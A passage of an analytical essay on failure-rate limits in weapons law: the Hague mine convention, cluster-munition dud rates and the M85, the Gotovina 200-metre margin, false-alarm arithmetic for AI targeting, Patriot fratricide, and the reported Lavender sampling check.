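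Commentators have drawn wider conclusions from the case. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that asking whether an AI system mistook a school for a base is too narrow, because such systems mainly amplify failures that already exist. A contributor to the legal site Lawfare thinks that bad data probably led to the strike, and that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and more widely. The number of targets makes this a serious concern. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If one in a thousand had been mislabelled, thirteen strikes would have hit the wrong place.

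Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Her point was that a person who approves a target may lack the time or information to question it. At Minab, an analyst had recorded the information seven years earlier, but in a system that was not connected to the main military database. A more accurate missile or a better image classifier would not have helped unless a person or program had been assigned to compare the target list with that note.

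## Failure rates and distances that weapons law has set as limits

Governments and judges have set numerical limits on simple failures, such as a mine that stays live too long or a shell that lands too far from any military target, but no treaty or court has set a tolerable rate for mistakes like the one at Minab, where the missile flew accurately but the target list was wrong. The existing limits are the nearest precedents for a reliability threshold on autonomous weapons, though few of them worked as their drafters had hoped.

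### Mines that must become harmless

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and many drifted into open water. The delegation from China, which had stayed neutral, told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that the mines had killed more than 500 Chinese sailors and fishermen. The conference responded with Convention VIII. Article 1 forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

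Article 1 limits how long a weapon may stay dangerous with nobody controlling it, so a mine could sink a neutral fishing boat in its first hour and still comply.

The treaty made no one responsible for testing the mines, and states whose mines fell short only had to convert them "as soon as possible". It also applied only in wars where every belligerent had joined it. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and does not cover influence mines, which sense a passing ship's magnetism or noise, but it has shaped customary law on sea mines.

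In 1996, governments set percentage limits for land mines in the Technical Annex of the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*. The limits apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and to those laid by hand outside marked areas. At most 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup feature must disable enough of the rest that at most one activated mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If a force scatters 10,000 mines and all of them arm, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to ten may still be able to kill after 120 days.

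Both figures cover only activated mines, so they exclude mines that land without arming, even though these are full of explosive. They also do not depend on whom a mine kills, so one that kills a child on the twenty-ninth day has performed to specification.

States show compliance mostly by declaring it. Their annual reports under Article 13 may describe the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and Article 14 requires parties to consult one another about problems. The protocol prescribes no test, sample size or inspector for the two failure limits. States that could not meet the limits immediately could also defer them for up to nine years for mines they already had. The annex's detectability requirement is far easier to enforce, because anyone with a mine and a detector can quickly check whether the mine gives a signal equal to that of eight grams of iron.

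In 1997 most countries agreed in the Ottawa treaty to ban anti-personnel mines rather than regulate them. The United States never joined, and five European states that border Russia have recently left. In a memo ordering a review of American landmine policy, the Department of War asked for a new policy with no geographic limits on using mines. If that policy is adopted, the 1996 limits on failure rates, which do bind the United States, would be among the main restraints left.

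### The American 1 per cent standard

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small bomblets. Those that fail to explode can kill farmers and children decades later. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) reports that some manufacturers claim a failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent, while people who clear the ground afterwards frequently find rates of 10 to 30 per cent.

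In June 2008 the Pentagon decided that cluster munitions used after 2018 must leave less than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded, a rule no commander could waive. Until the end of 2018, combatant commanders could approve weapons with higher failure rates.

On 30 November 2017, a month before the final year of the transition, the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, signed a policy that postponed the ban indefinitely (Human Rights Watch 2017). Combatant commanders may now use the old stock in extreme situations, and the Pentagon will keep it until it has enough better weapons.

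Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, gave a serious reason for the change, saying that keeping the deadline would have created a "self-imposed capability gap" while Russia and others fielded new weapons. Officials also pointed to a possible war with North Korea. Boone added that the new policy mostly kept the 1 per cent standard. That is partly true for purchases, because the Pentagon promised to buy only cluster munitions that meet the standard or have "advanced features" to reduce the danger from duds. But the standard no longer restricts which munitions can be fired. The Pentagon had set that restriction with a deadline ten years away, and dropped it when commanders were about to lose a weapon.

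Congress had barred exports of cluster munitions that fail more than 1 per cent of the time, but in 2023 President Biden waived the bar to send artillery shells to Ukraine. The Pentagon put their failure rate at no more than 2.35 per cent. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, by Norwegian People's Aid, estimates a failure rate of at least 20 per cent for the types of bomblet involved, based on the organisation's experience of clearing them.

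### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

The best evidence on why such estimates differ comes from one Israeli bomblet, the M85. A 155-millimetre shell carries 49 of them, each with a small delay fuze meant to destroy it if it does not explode on landing. Before 2008 the M85 was widely thought to be the best of its kind. The British army fired 102,802 of them in southern Iraq in 2003, and commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent. A Norwegian ordnance expert who worked there recalled finding two to four duds per shell, which would be 4 to 8 per cent.

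Nobody recorded the Iraqi duds systematically, but researchers could study duds more closely after Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examined six strike sites in southern Lebanon in detail. Three had enough evidence left to work out how many shells had hit them, and their failure rates were at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent. No firm figure was possible for the other three, but 1 per cent was not credible there either. At one of them, about twenty duds lay in a patch 50 metres square, and a 1 per cent failure rate would have required some forty shells to hit that patch.

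The sample was biased towards high failure rates, because the researchers learned of a site only if somebody had found duds there, and they did not offer 10 per cent as an average for the whole war. Leaving out shells that had failed to open properly lowered their figures, and at one site this excluded 43 duds from three shells. One of the three organisations behind the study, Norwegian People's Aid, campaigned for a ban, but another was the Norwegian military's research institute. It seems safe to conclude that combat failure rates were many times the advertised rate.

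Norway had tested its own M85s in the autumn of 2006. Gunners fired 192 shells onto a flat gravel range, and 104 of the 9,408 bomblets failed, a published average of 1.11 per cent. The failure rate was 0.92 per cent with the smaller firing charge, within Norway's limit of 1 per cent, but 1.47 per cent with the larger. Larger charges spin the shell faster and put more stress on the bomblets, and some other armies' guns can fire with even larger charges. A limit on the average failure rate would therefore have allowed a commander to exceed that rate whenever a distant target required a larger charge.

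The hard ground also made the M85 look more reliable. Nearly every bomblet exploded on impact, so the self-destruct fuzes, the reason for buying the weapon, were needed only 35 times, and they failed in nine of those cases. Without them the overall failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent, so they made little difference on that range. On mud or among olive trees, far more bomblets would have depended on them.

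Some manufacturers also lowered their stated failure rates by counting only "hazardous" duds, meaning those that had fully armed. The M85's advertised rate on that measure was 0.06 per cent. A protocol Germany proposed in 2007 would have used this kind of count. Norwegian researchers expected unarmed duds to be stable, but when they put 133 of them from two types of bomblet in a cement mixer for up to half an hour each to imitate rough handling, 32 exploded.

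Even a 1 per cent failure rate in combat would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, where clearance authorities estimated that about four million bomblets of all types fell. King and colleagues also quote an earlier Human Rights Watch finding that the promise of a low failure rate "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85, much as accurate bombs had led planners to accept targets in the middle of cities.

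The origin of the 1 per cent figure is unclear. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Landmine Action suspected that producers and armies had settled on the lowest rate they could reach in tests. If so, the figure was not based on a judgment about how many farmers' deaths would be acceptable.

### The 2008 treaty and the states outside it

While these results were coming in, more than a hundred governments were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians. Several wanted to exempt bomblets that had self-destruct fuzes or stayed below a maximum failure rate, and Britain sought an exemption for its M85s until the last days of the talks. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in May 2008, sets no maximum failure rate. It exempts a weapon only if it has fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can detect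 and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivation feature.

An inspector can count the submunitions in a shell and weigh one without firing anything. The limit on numbers also caps the harm from duds, which a percentage limit cannot do, because a shell with two submunitions can leave at most two duds. But the rule would ban a shell with twelve perfectly reliable submunitions and permit one with two unreliable ones.

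The Convention on Cluster Munitions has worked well among its parties. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2026) reports that 42 of the 112 states parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, and that there has been no confirmed use by any party since joining. Most of the states whose armies are most likely to fight a large war have not joined, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine have used cluster munitions recently, and the weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Russia cast the only other vote against it.

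Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, a withdrawal the ICRC called unprecedented for a global humanitarian treaty. Its notice of withdrawal argued that improved safety and self-destruct mechanisms now "minimize humanitarian concerns", the same argument that had been made for the M85. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the 2007 M85 study in reply, and its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) denies that any submunition can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. The study cannot prove this about fuzes built since 2007, but a government that relies on newer fuzes ought to produce field results, and so far none has.

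The American army's latest purchase shows how little outsiders can learn about a weapon's failure rate. The army has agreed to buy at least $210 million worth of XM1208 shells from a manufacturer that the Israeli government owns. When The Intercept (2026) asked for the failure rate, an army spokesman replied that the shell had passed all required testing, "including compliance with the DoD Cluster Munition Policy". The 2017 policy accepts either a rate below 1 per cent or "advanced features", so the reply does not establish that the shell's rate is below 1 per cent. Jacobs and Houlahan, two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, have asked Hegseth for the dud rate and the test conditions behind it.

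### Two hundred metres in the Gotovina case

Judges have also tried to use a number to help decide what gunners were aiming at. In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina, a region Serb rebels had held for four years, and shelled Knin, the rebel capital, and three smaller towns. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later tried Ante Gotovina, the general in charge of that part of the offensive. The judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets in the towns or at the towns themselves, and much of their evidence was where some of the shells had landed.

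The judges drew up a list of military targets in each town and allowed a margin of 200 metres around each. They treated shells that fell within the margin as aimed at that target, and shells that fell further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. About one shell in twenty fell outside these margins. This and other evidence, including Gotovina's order to put the towns under artillery fire, persuaded the judges that the attacks were indiscriminate. In April 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Mladen Markač, who had commanded Croatia's special police, to 18.

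The appeals chamber overturned both convictions in November 2012 by three votes to two. It found that no evidence supported the 200-metre margin and that the trial judges had never explained how they chose it. Artillery experts had testified that a shell's error depends on the gun, the range, the wind and the temperature, but the trial judges had applied the same margin to guns and rocket launchers in all four towns. Without the margin, the majority thought the remaining evidence was too weak. The gunners might, for example, have been firing at military vehicles moving through the streets.

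Military lawyers had criticised the trial judgment from the start. A group of American, British and Canadian experts, several of them retired officers, tried to submit a brief to the appeals chamber, which declined it. They thought that landing some 95 per cent of unguided shells within 200 metres of a target was good gunnery. They also objected to inferring a commander's intentions from the locations of craters, and feared that an impossible standard would give armies an incentive to put their headquarters among houses.

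Two judges dissented from the acquittal. Fausto Pocar wrote that the appeal judgment "contradicts any sense of justice". Carmel Agius accepted that the trial judges had failed to justify their margin but thought the other evidence, taken together, still mattered. The majority never said what margin would have been right, so the next court to judge the shelling of a town has no figure to start from.

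The majority was right about the number. Its treatment of the remaining evidence is less convincing, because a shell that lands many hundreds of metres from any known target needs an explanation whatever the proper margin is. A court could do better by setting a separate margin for each weapon and range, based on firing tables and the day's weather. Such a margin would be harder to announce in advance and would depend on the attacking army's records.

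### Why a dud is easier to count than a wrong target

A dud rate is among the simplest measures of weapon performance, because each shell holds a known number of bomblets and each bomblet either explodes or does not. Even so, governments and manufacturers disagreed about whether to count unarmed duds and which firing charges to include in the average.

Counting the errors of a weapon that selects its own targets requires knowing who the victims were and what they were doing. This is harder than counting duds, because a clearance worker can still photograph a dud a year after the war, when nobody can photograph whether a dead man had been about to surrender. Testers also have to choose what to divide the errors by, since a drone that examines 10,000 people and strikes twenty could have a very low error rate per person examined and a very high one per strike.

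A classifier's test results would probably predict its battlefield performance even less well than the M85's did. Soft ground and fast spin made the M85 bomblets fail more often, but a classifier will face enemy soldiers who study it and look for ways to defeat it. They may hide from it, or disguise a civilian truck as a launcher so that the attacker wastes a weapon and kills a driver.

Outsiders could correct the M85's advertised failure rate without Israel releasing its firing data, because the duds stayed in the ground where anyone trained could collect them. With an autonomous weapon, the most useful evidence would be the images the software acted on, and the attacker would have those, if the weapon sent them back before it exploded.

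Negotiators might therefore prefer to copy the 2008 convention and regulate features that an inspector can check, such as how long a weapon may search or what kinds of object it may attack. That would avoid arguments over percentages but leave the accuracy of target selection unmeasured. The convention already has this gap. Some of the shells it exempts release two submunitions that scan the ground for vehicles and fire at what they find, so they are autonomous weapons. To qualify for the exemption, each submunition must be able to detect and engage a single target object, but the treaty doesn't limit how often that object may be a civilian vehicle.

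## What reliability means when the weapon selects the target

Most published success rates for AI-guided drones, like the accuracy figures for guided bombs, measure whether the weapon reaches its target, not whether the target was the right one. The best-known figures come from Ukraine. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS in March 2025, puts the success rate at about 70 to 80 per cent for drones that steer themselves, against 10 to 20 per cent for drones that a pilot flies all the way. Crews often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Much of the gain comes from resisting jamming, since onboard software can keep steering after the radio link fails. The head of a Ukrainian firm that makes such software told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's success rate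 had risen from 20 to 80 per cent with his products, though the result was preliminary and he had an interest in publicising it.

A single percentage like this can fail to distinguish between four requirements. The weapon has to fly and detonate, hit its aiming point, correctly classify what its camera sees, and attack only what its commander intended. Correct classification does not guarantee the last of these. Suppose a commander releases a drone to destroy tanks around a crossroads, and it hits a tank that the commander's own side captured the day before. The drone worked, hit its aiming point and classified the tank correctly, but it attacked its own side.

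The Ukrainian figures cover the first two, though the second only loosely, because CSIS notes that precision is "not very high" and that units expect a hit within a reasonable radius. They leave out classification, since a pilot usually still picks the target. If pilots pick the wrong vehicle twice in a hundred launches, a 15 per cent success rate gives 0.3 hits on wrong vehicles per hundred launches, and a 75 per cent rate gives 1.5. The share of hits that are mistakes stays at 2 per cent, but each launch is five times as likely to hit people the pilot has misidentified.

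Some Ukrainian drones now seem to choose their own targets. An October 2026 Radio Svoboda report, whose headline translates as "Found it, struck it. Now without an operator", quoted a soldier who said the AI could detect a target a kilometre away before the person noticed it. A month earlier, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, had reported that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator. There seem to be no public figures for how often these drones choose the wrong target.

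### False alarms, missed targets and wrongful strikes

Describing how well a weapon selects targets requires at least three numbers. The false-alarm rate is the share of protected persons or objects the system examines that it wrongly classifies as targets. The missed-target rate is the share of lawful targets it examines but fails to recognise. The wrongful-engagement share is the share of its strikes that it directs at protected persons or objects. Testers can measure the first two rates for a good set of labelled images. The wrongful-engagement share also depends on how common lawful targets are where the weapon is searching, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

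Suppose a drone system examines 10,000 vehicles, detects 95 per cent of the lawful targets, has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and strikes everything it classifies as a target.

| | 100 lawful targets among 10,000 vehicles | 5,000 lawful targets among 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets struck | 95 | 4,750 |
| Protected vehicles struck | 99 | 50 |
| Wrongful-engagement share | 51% | about 1% |

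The software is identical in both columns. In the first, the system examines 9,900 protected vehicles and wrongly identifies 1 per cent of them as targets. That makes 99 false alarms, slightly more than the number of real targets it finds. In general, if *p* is the share of examined vehicles that are lawful targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the wrongful-engagement share is *f*(1 − *p*) divided by *f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*.

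When targets are rare, the share of strikes that are wrongful depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, *f*. Raising detection in the first case from 95 to 100 per cent would still leave about half the strikes wrongful. To bring that share down to 1 per cent, engineers would have to cut *f* to about one in 10,000, a hundredfold reduction.

Overall accuracy, the figure developers most like to quote, is nearly useless here. The system in the first case misses five targets and raises 99 false alarms, so it classifies 98.96 per cent of the vehicles correctly. Software that labelled every vehicle harmless would do slightly better, at 99 per cent, because it would be wrong only about the 100 targets.

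The share of targets also changes during a battle. After the first pass, five lawful targets remain among about 9,800 vehicles. If the mistakes are random, a second pass will strike about five targets and 98 protected vehicles, so 95 per cent of its strikes will be wrongful. A commander may therefore be able to justify using a weapon in the morning but not in the afternoon, even though the weapon has not changed.

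The false-alarm and missed-target rates trade off against each other. A classifier typically gives each object a score, and someone decides how high the score must be before the weapon fires. Requiring a higher score spares more civilians but misses more targets. The harm from a missed target depends on the task. A drone over a town that overlooks an armed man can usually look again, but a ship's gun that overlooks an incoming missile may get the crew killed. Even the wrongful-engagement share doesn't capture all the harm to civilians, because a strike that kills a soldier together with the family next door counts as correct. Judging that strike requires assessing proportionality, which none of these rates measures.

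### The Patriot in 2003

The American Patriot system, which tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them, faced a real case like the one in the first column during the invasion of Iraq. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* notes that its maker, Raytheon, has described it as having automated operations that a person can override. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine, with eight successes and a probable ninth. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

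Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, put the friendly-fire rate at two in eleven engagements, or 18 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the same two errors amount to roughly one shootdown per 20,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries deployed, the board reckoned that possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, which would put the rate at about one in a million observations or lower. All three rates are correct, but they use different denominators. Friendly aircraft are not legally protected objects, but the same arithmetic applies to an airliner.

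The interceptors hit what the batteries aimed at, but the system had misclassified the targets. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Friendly aircraft identify themselves through a coded radio exchange that should have caught such mistakes, but the equipment for it performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

The Defense Science Board also found that the operating rules did not suit the war in Iraq. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew has seconds to act and most of what approaches is hostile. Largely automatic firing made sense under those conditions. In Iraq, however, friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and nobody had adjusted the rules.

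According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. He described a culture of "trusting the system without question". An army board of inquiry called the Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley mostly blamed decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. That seems fair, since the operators had largely done what the army taught them.

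The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors reduce the number of friendly aircraft a battery has to classify, which lowers the number of errors at any given false-alarm rate without changing the classifier.

### Wood's argument that reliability belongs to a use

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), Nathan Wood, a philosopher who writes about military ethics, argues that asking how reliable a weapon is makes sense only if we specify its task, who will use it and where. He is responding to critics who say autonomous weapons are too unreliable to distinguish combatants from civilians. He thinks the evidence will seldom support such a blanket conclusion.

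His simplest example is a rifle, where reliability means only how rarely it jams. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory will jam more often in a forest, more often still in a swamp and perhaps most often in a sandy desert. Jamming also depends on the user. A trained marine clears sand from the breech and keeps more from getting in, and so may get better results in the desert than a novice would somewhere easier. He suggests that if even jamming has no single rate, there is little hope of one for recognising targets.

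Wood's other main example is an anti-radiation missile, which generally homes on the strongest radio source in its field of view and usually cannot tell a military radar from a civilian one. If a crew fires it at an air-defence battery near a working civilian airport, it may destroy the airport's radar. Wood says such missiles "predictably misbehave", but he denies that this makes them unreliable. He argues that the missile did what its design would lead people to expect, and that the fault lies with the people who used it where they should not have.

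This is persuasive for a missile whose main limitation can be stated in one line of a manual. It is less persuasive for a classifier trained on a million images, because its makers may not know which vehicles it will misidentify, and a crew can hardly be negligent for ignoring a limitation nobody knew about. Wood replies to a version of this worry that combat dogs and human soldiers are opaque too, and can still be highly reliable. That is true, but we trust a dog because of its record, and that record is evidence only for conditions like those the dog has already worked in.

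The 2026 version of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It also holds that a commander's advance assessment must cover every strike the weapon might make.

Wood's argument defeats a single reliability threshold for a weapon, but it does not obviously defeat a threshold for each use. For example, a rule might allow a given drone, with a crew of a given standard, to hunt armoured vehicles within two kilometres of a front line in daylight if at most one strike in 200 would be wrongful. Wood could probably accept a rule like this, because he wants reliability assessments to guide particular uses.

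The rule would still be awkward to apply. Ten kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather, four standards of crew and three common enemy tactics already make 600 combinations, and a government will not test a weapon thoroughly in each. The more narrowly it defines a use, the better the reliability figure fits that use, but the fewer trials support the figure. Conditions also change during a mission. Wood mentions that a sandstorm can make a system unreliable when it was highly reliable an hour earlier. Somebody then has to judge whether today's conditions still match the tested ones, and the threshold doesn't help with that judgment. A commander would also have to estimate how many lawful targets are in the area, and the earlier arithmetic shows how much depends on that estimate.

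Wood thinks that clearing an enemy trench with autonomous drones may need little supervision if the attack is kept to a small area and a short time. He compares it to shelling the trench, since gunners make no fresh judgment about each shell. The example works at first because nearly everyone in the trench is a lawful target. But as the attack goes on, more of the survivors will be wounded or trying to surrender, and the law protects them. The share of lawful targets therefore falls, as it does among the vehicles on a second pass. The comparison with shelling may also be too lenient, because a drone comes close enough for its camera to record raised hands, while a howitzer fires from several kilometres away.

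### Unfamiliar conditions, deception and shared errors

Even a carefully measured rate for a particular use can fail to hold in the field, partly because the weapon encounters things that were missing from its training. A classifier trained on summer photographs of trucks may do badly when snow covers their roofs. It may still report high confidence, because its score measures how closely an object resembles what it learned and may not fall when the scene is unfamiliar. CSIS lists harsh weather, fast-moving targets and camouflage among the things that have slowed Ukraine's use of AI. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russia's Lancet-3 drones had automatic lock-on glitches. Russian and Ukrainian forces both had trouble with machine-learning drones at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to expanding their use of drones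 that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable.

Reliability is also hard to assure in autonomous systems other than weapons. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, but trials on physical hardware showed gaps. They conclude that the assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments remains unresolved. Weapons face a further difficulty because an enemy, unlike debris, may try to deceive them.

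An enemy will try to make a targeting system fail, so the system's error rate can change after it is measured. Suppose a classifier misses one launcher in twenty, all of them under a certain pattern of netting. Once the other side works this out, it will put the same netting over every launcher, and the missed-target rate will go from 5 per cent, which was accurate before the enemy adapted, to nearly 100.

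CSIS reports that Ukrainian recognition software sometimes detects decoys and camouflage that would fool a person. But the models need constant retraining on new images as Russian forces change their methods, so a reliability rate that a laboratory measured in spring may be out of date by autumn.

Deception can even make a weapon look better than it is. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building when a data feed that has always been dependable shows civilians walking past it. The enemy has taken over the feed and invented the civilians, but by coincidence real civilians are walking past at that moment. Holding fire would be the correct decision, and an error count would include it as a success, but the feed would have shown the same picture if the street had been empty. Philosophers call this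 a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who used such examples in 1963 to argue that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. A weapon's right answer is evidence of reliability only if the system would have given a different answer had the facts been different.

Copies of the same software also share their errors. In the first vehicle example, the system wrongly struck 99 of 9,900 protected vehicles, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Human gunners with the same rate would probably have spread their 99 mistakes across different types of vehicle in different places. If every drone runs the same program, all 99 might be water tankers of a single make that resembles a missile launcher. Every drone would attack every such tanker it saw, and a whole district could lose its water supply in a morning.

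Shared errors also weaken the safeguard of sending a second drone to confirm what the first has found. If two observers each independently make mistakes 1 per cent of the time, they will both be wrong about the same truck only once in 10,000 cases. Two copies of one classifier, looking from similar angles, may both be wrong nearly once in a hundred. The databases that failed to show the Chinese embassy in Belgrade also shared an error. However, engineers who discover a shared error can correct it in every drone with one update, whereas an army has to retrain gunners one by one.

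### The 90 per cent check on Lavender

The most detailed public account of an army using an error rate to authorise targeting is Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers described a program, Lavender, that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. Lavender was a decision-support system, since people ordered the strikes, but the officers said they often spent about twenty seconds on a name and checked only that the target was male.

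The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists.

In its reply to *The Guardian*, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. A later IDF statement called reports that such tools choose targets autonomously or break the law "completely false".

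*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems. But Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data-science centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. That sounds very much like predicting who is a militant, which makes that part of the denial hard to accept. The recording doesn't settle how officers used the results in the war, and the evidence on that is the word of six unnamed people against an official denial.

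If the officers are right, the staff sampled people the system had already selected, so the 90 per cent estimates how much of the list was correct. Unlike the 1 per cent false-alarm rate in the vehicle example, it already accounts for the rarity of militants. On a list of 37,000 names, the remaining 10 per cent is about 3,700 people wrongly selected. That is a false-alarm rate of less than two in a thousand across Gaza's 2.3 million people, far better than the vehicle classifier's, but about seven in a thousand among adult men, who are roughly a quarter of the population. Scoring large numbers of children whom nobody expected to be militants would therefore lower the false-alarm rate without reducing the number of people wrongly selected.

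Several things suggest that the true share of wrongful targets was above 10 per cent. The check tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil government, so it could count people outside the armed wing as correct targets. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the system brought up police officers and civil defence staff when the army used a broader definition of an operative. A sample drawn at a stricter threshold does not measure the error rate among the names that a looser one adds, and those names have the lowest scores.

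Mistakes could also occur after the scoring. According to Abraham, B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking the target's sex would not catch these errors. Sometimes the intended target was not at home when the bomb fell. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under that rule, even a list with no wrong names would have led to large numbers of civilian deaths, and the 90 per cent figure would not have reflected those deaths.

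If the army is right that analysts examined each target independently, some of the wrong names never led to a strike, and the 10 per cent figure overstates the error rate of the strikes. The sample also did not measure how many militants the software missed.

B. still defended the reliance on Lavender. He said he trusted the statistics far more than he would trust "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", since the machine did the work coldly. He may have been right, but the check his colleagues described covered only the machine. To know, the army would also have needed to measure how often grieving soldiers picked the wrong person.

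## As good as a human soldier, or better

The officer who trusted Lavender over a grieving soldier was comparing it with the human baseline, the error rate of people doing the same targeting task under the same conditions. Most proposals for a reliability threshold make this comparison, but few specify whether the baseline should be how well soldiers actually perform or how well they ought to perform, which can differ greatly.

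In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow distinguishes matching a human soldier from outperforming one. The article is about a single task, recognising that an enemy is surrendering, and sets out three standards of reliability that a weapon might have to meet.

### Three standards for recognising surrender

Sparrow's lowest standard, which he calls the empirical standard, is what soldiers achieve in the field. His "reasonable expectation standard" is what soldiers would achieve if they all made every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy had surrendered. It is higher because in practice some soldiers are negligent and some do not try. His most demanding standard is near perfection. He does not require perfection because nobody can prove that a system will never fail.

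Suppose a hundred enemy soldiers clearly surrender and the opposing troops shoot fifteen of them. They shoot ten out of carelessness or revenge, and five because smoke or darkness hid the signal even though they were trying to see it. A weapon that shot fifteen would meet the empirical standard, and one that shot five would meet the reasonable expectation standard. A near-perfect weapon might have to shoot fewer than one in a thousand surrendering soldiers.

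The choice of standard depends partly on why attacking a surrendered soldier is wrong. On Sparrow's account, consequentialists, who judge the rules of war by their results, should accept the empirical standard, since a weapon that meets it does no more harm than the soldiers it replaces. People who think a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked should ask for at least the reasonable expectation standard, because an army owes that soldier as much care when it sends a machine as when it sends human soldiers.

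Sparrow also sketches an argument for requiring near perfection. A soldier who takes every reasonable care and still shoots a surrendering enemy may deserve no blame, but has still breached the obligation not to attack such a person. People fail to meet this obligation partly because their senses and attention are limited, and machines have no obvious upper limit of that kind. He thinks this argument is contentious but defensible, and he does not choose between the standards.

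Consequentialists may need to set a higher threshold than he suggests, because they should compare a weapon with the best available alternative, which may be better-trained soldiers. If an extra month of training would cut the fifteen wrongful shootings to eight, a weapon that would cause fifteen is a poor choice, even though it does as well as the army's current soldiers.

### Why surrender is a hard test

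Sparrow assumes that machines can tell military from civilian objects in at least some settings, such as tanks from cars. Surrender is harder to recognise because it is an action. A weapon has to detect that a soldier has dropped a rifle, left cover and raised both hands, and the accepted signals vary between countries and kinds of unit. He concludes that recognising surrender means recognising that someone intends both to stop fighting and to make this so plain that the enemy could not reasonably miss it.

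Some people pretend to surrender in order to attack, which the law forbids as perfidy. A weapon that accepted every signal of surrender would spare anyone who kept their hands up until it flew away, while one that discounted such signals would kill people who meant them. A drone also cannot take prisoners. Sparrow notes that soldiers who surrender to a machine with no troops nearby could rightly rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time, and that armies might then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

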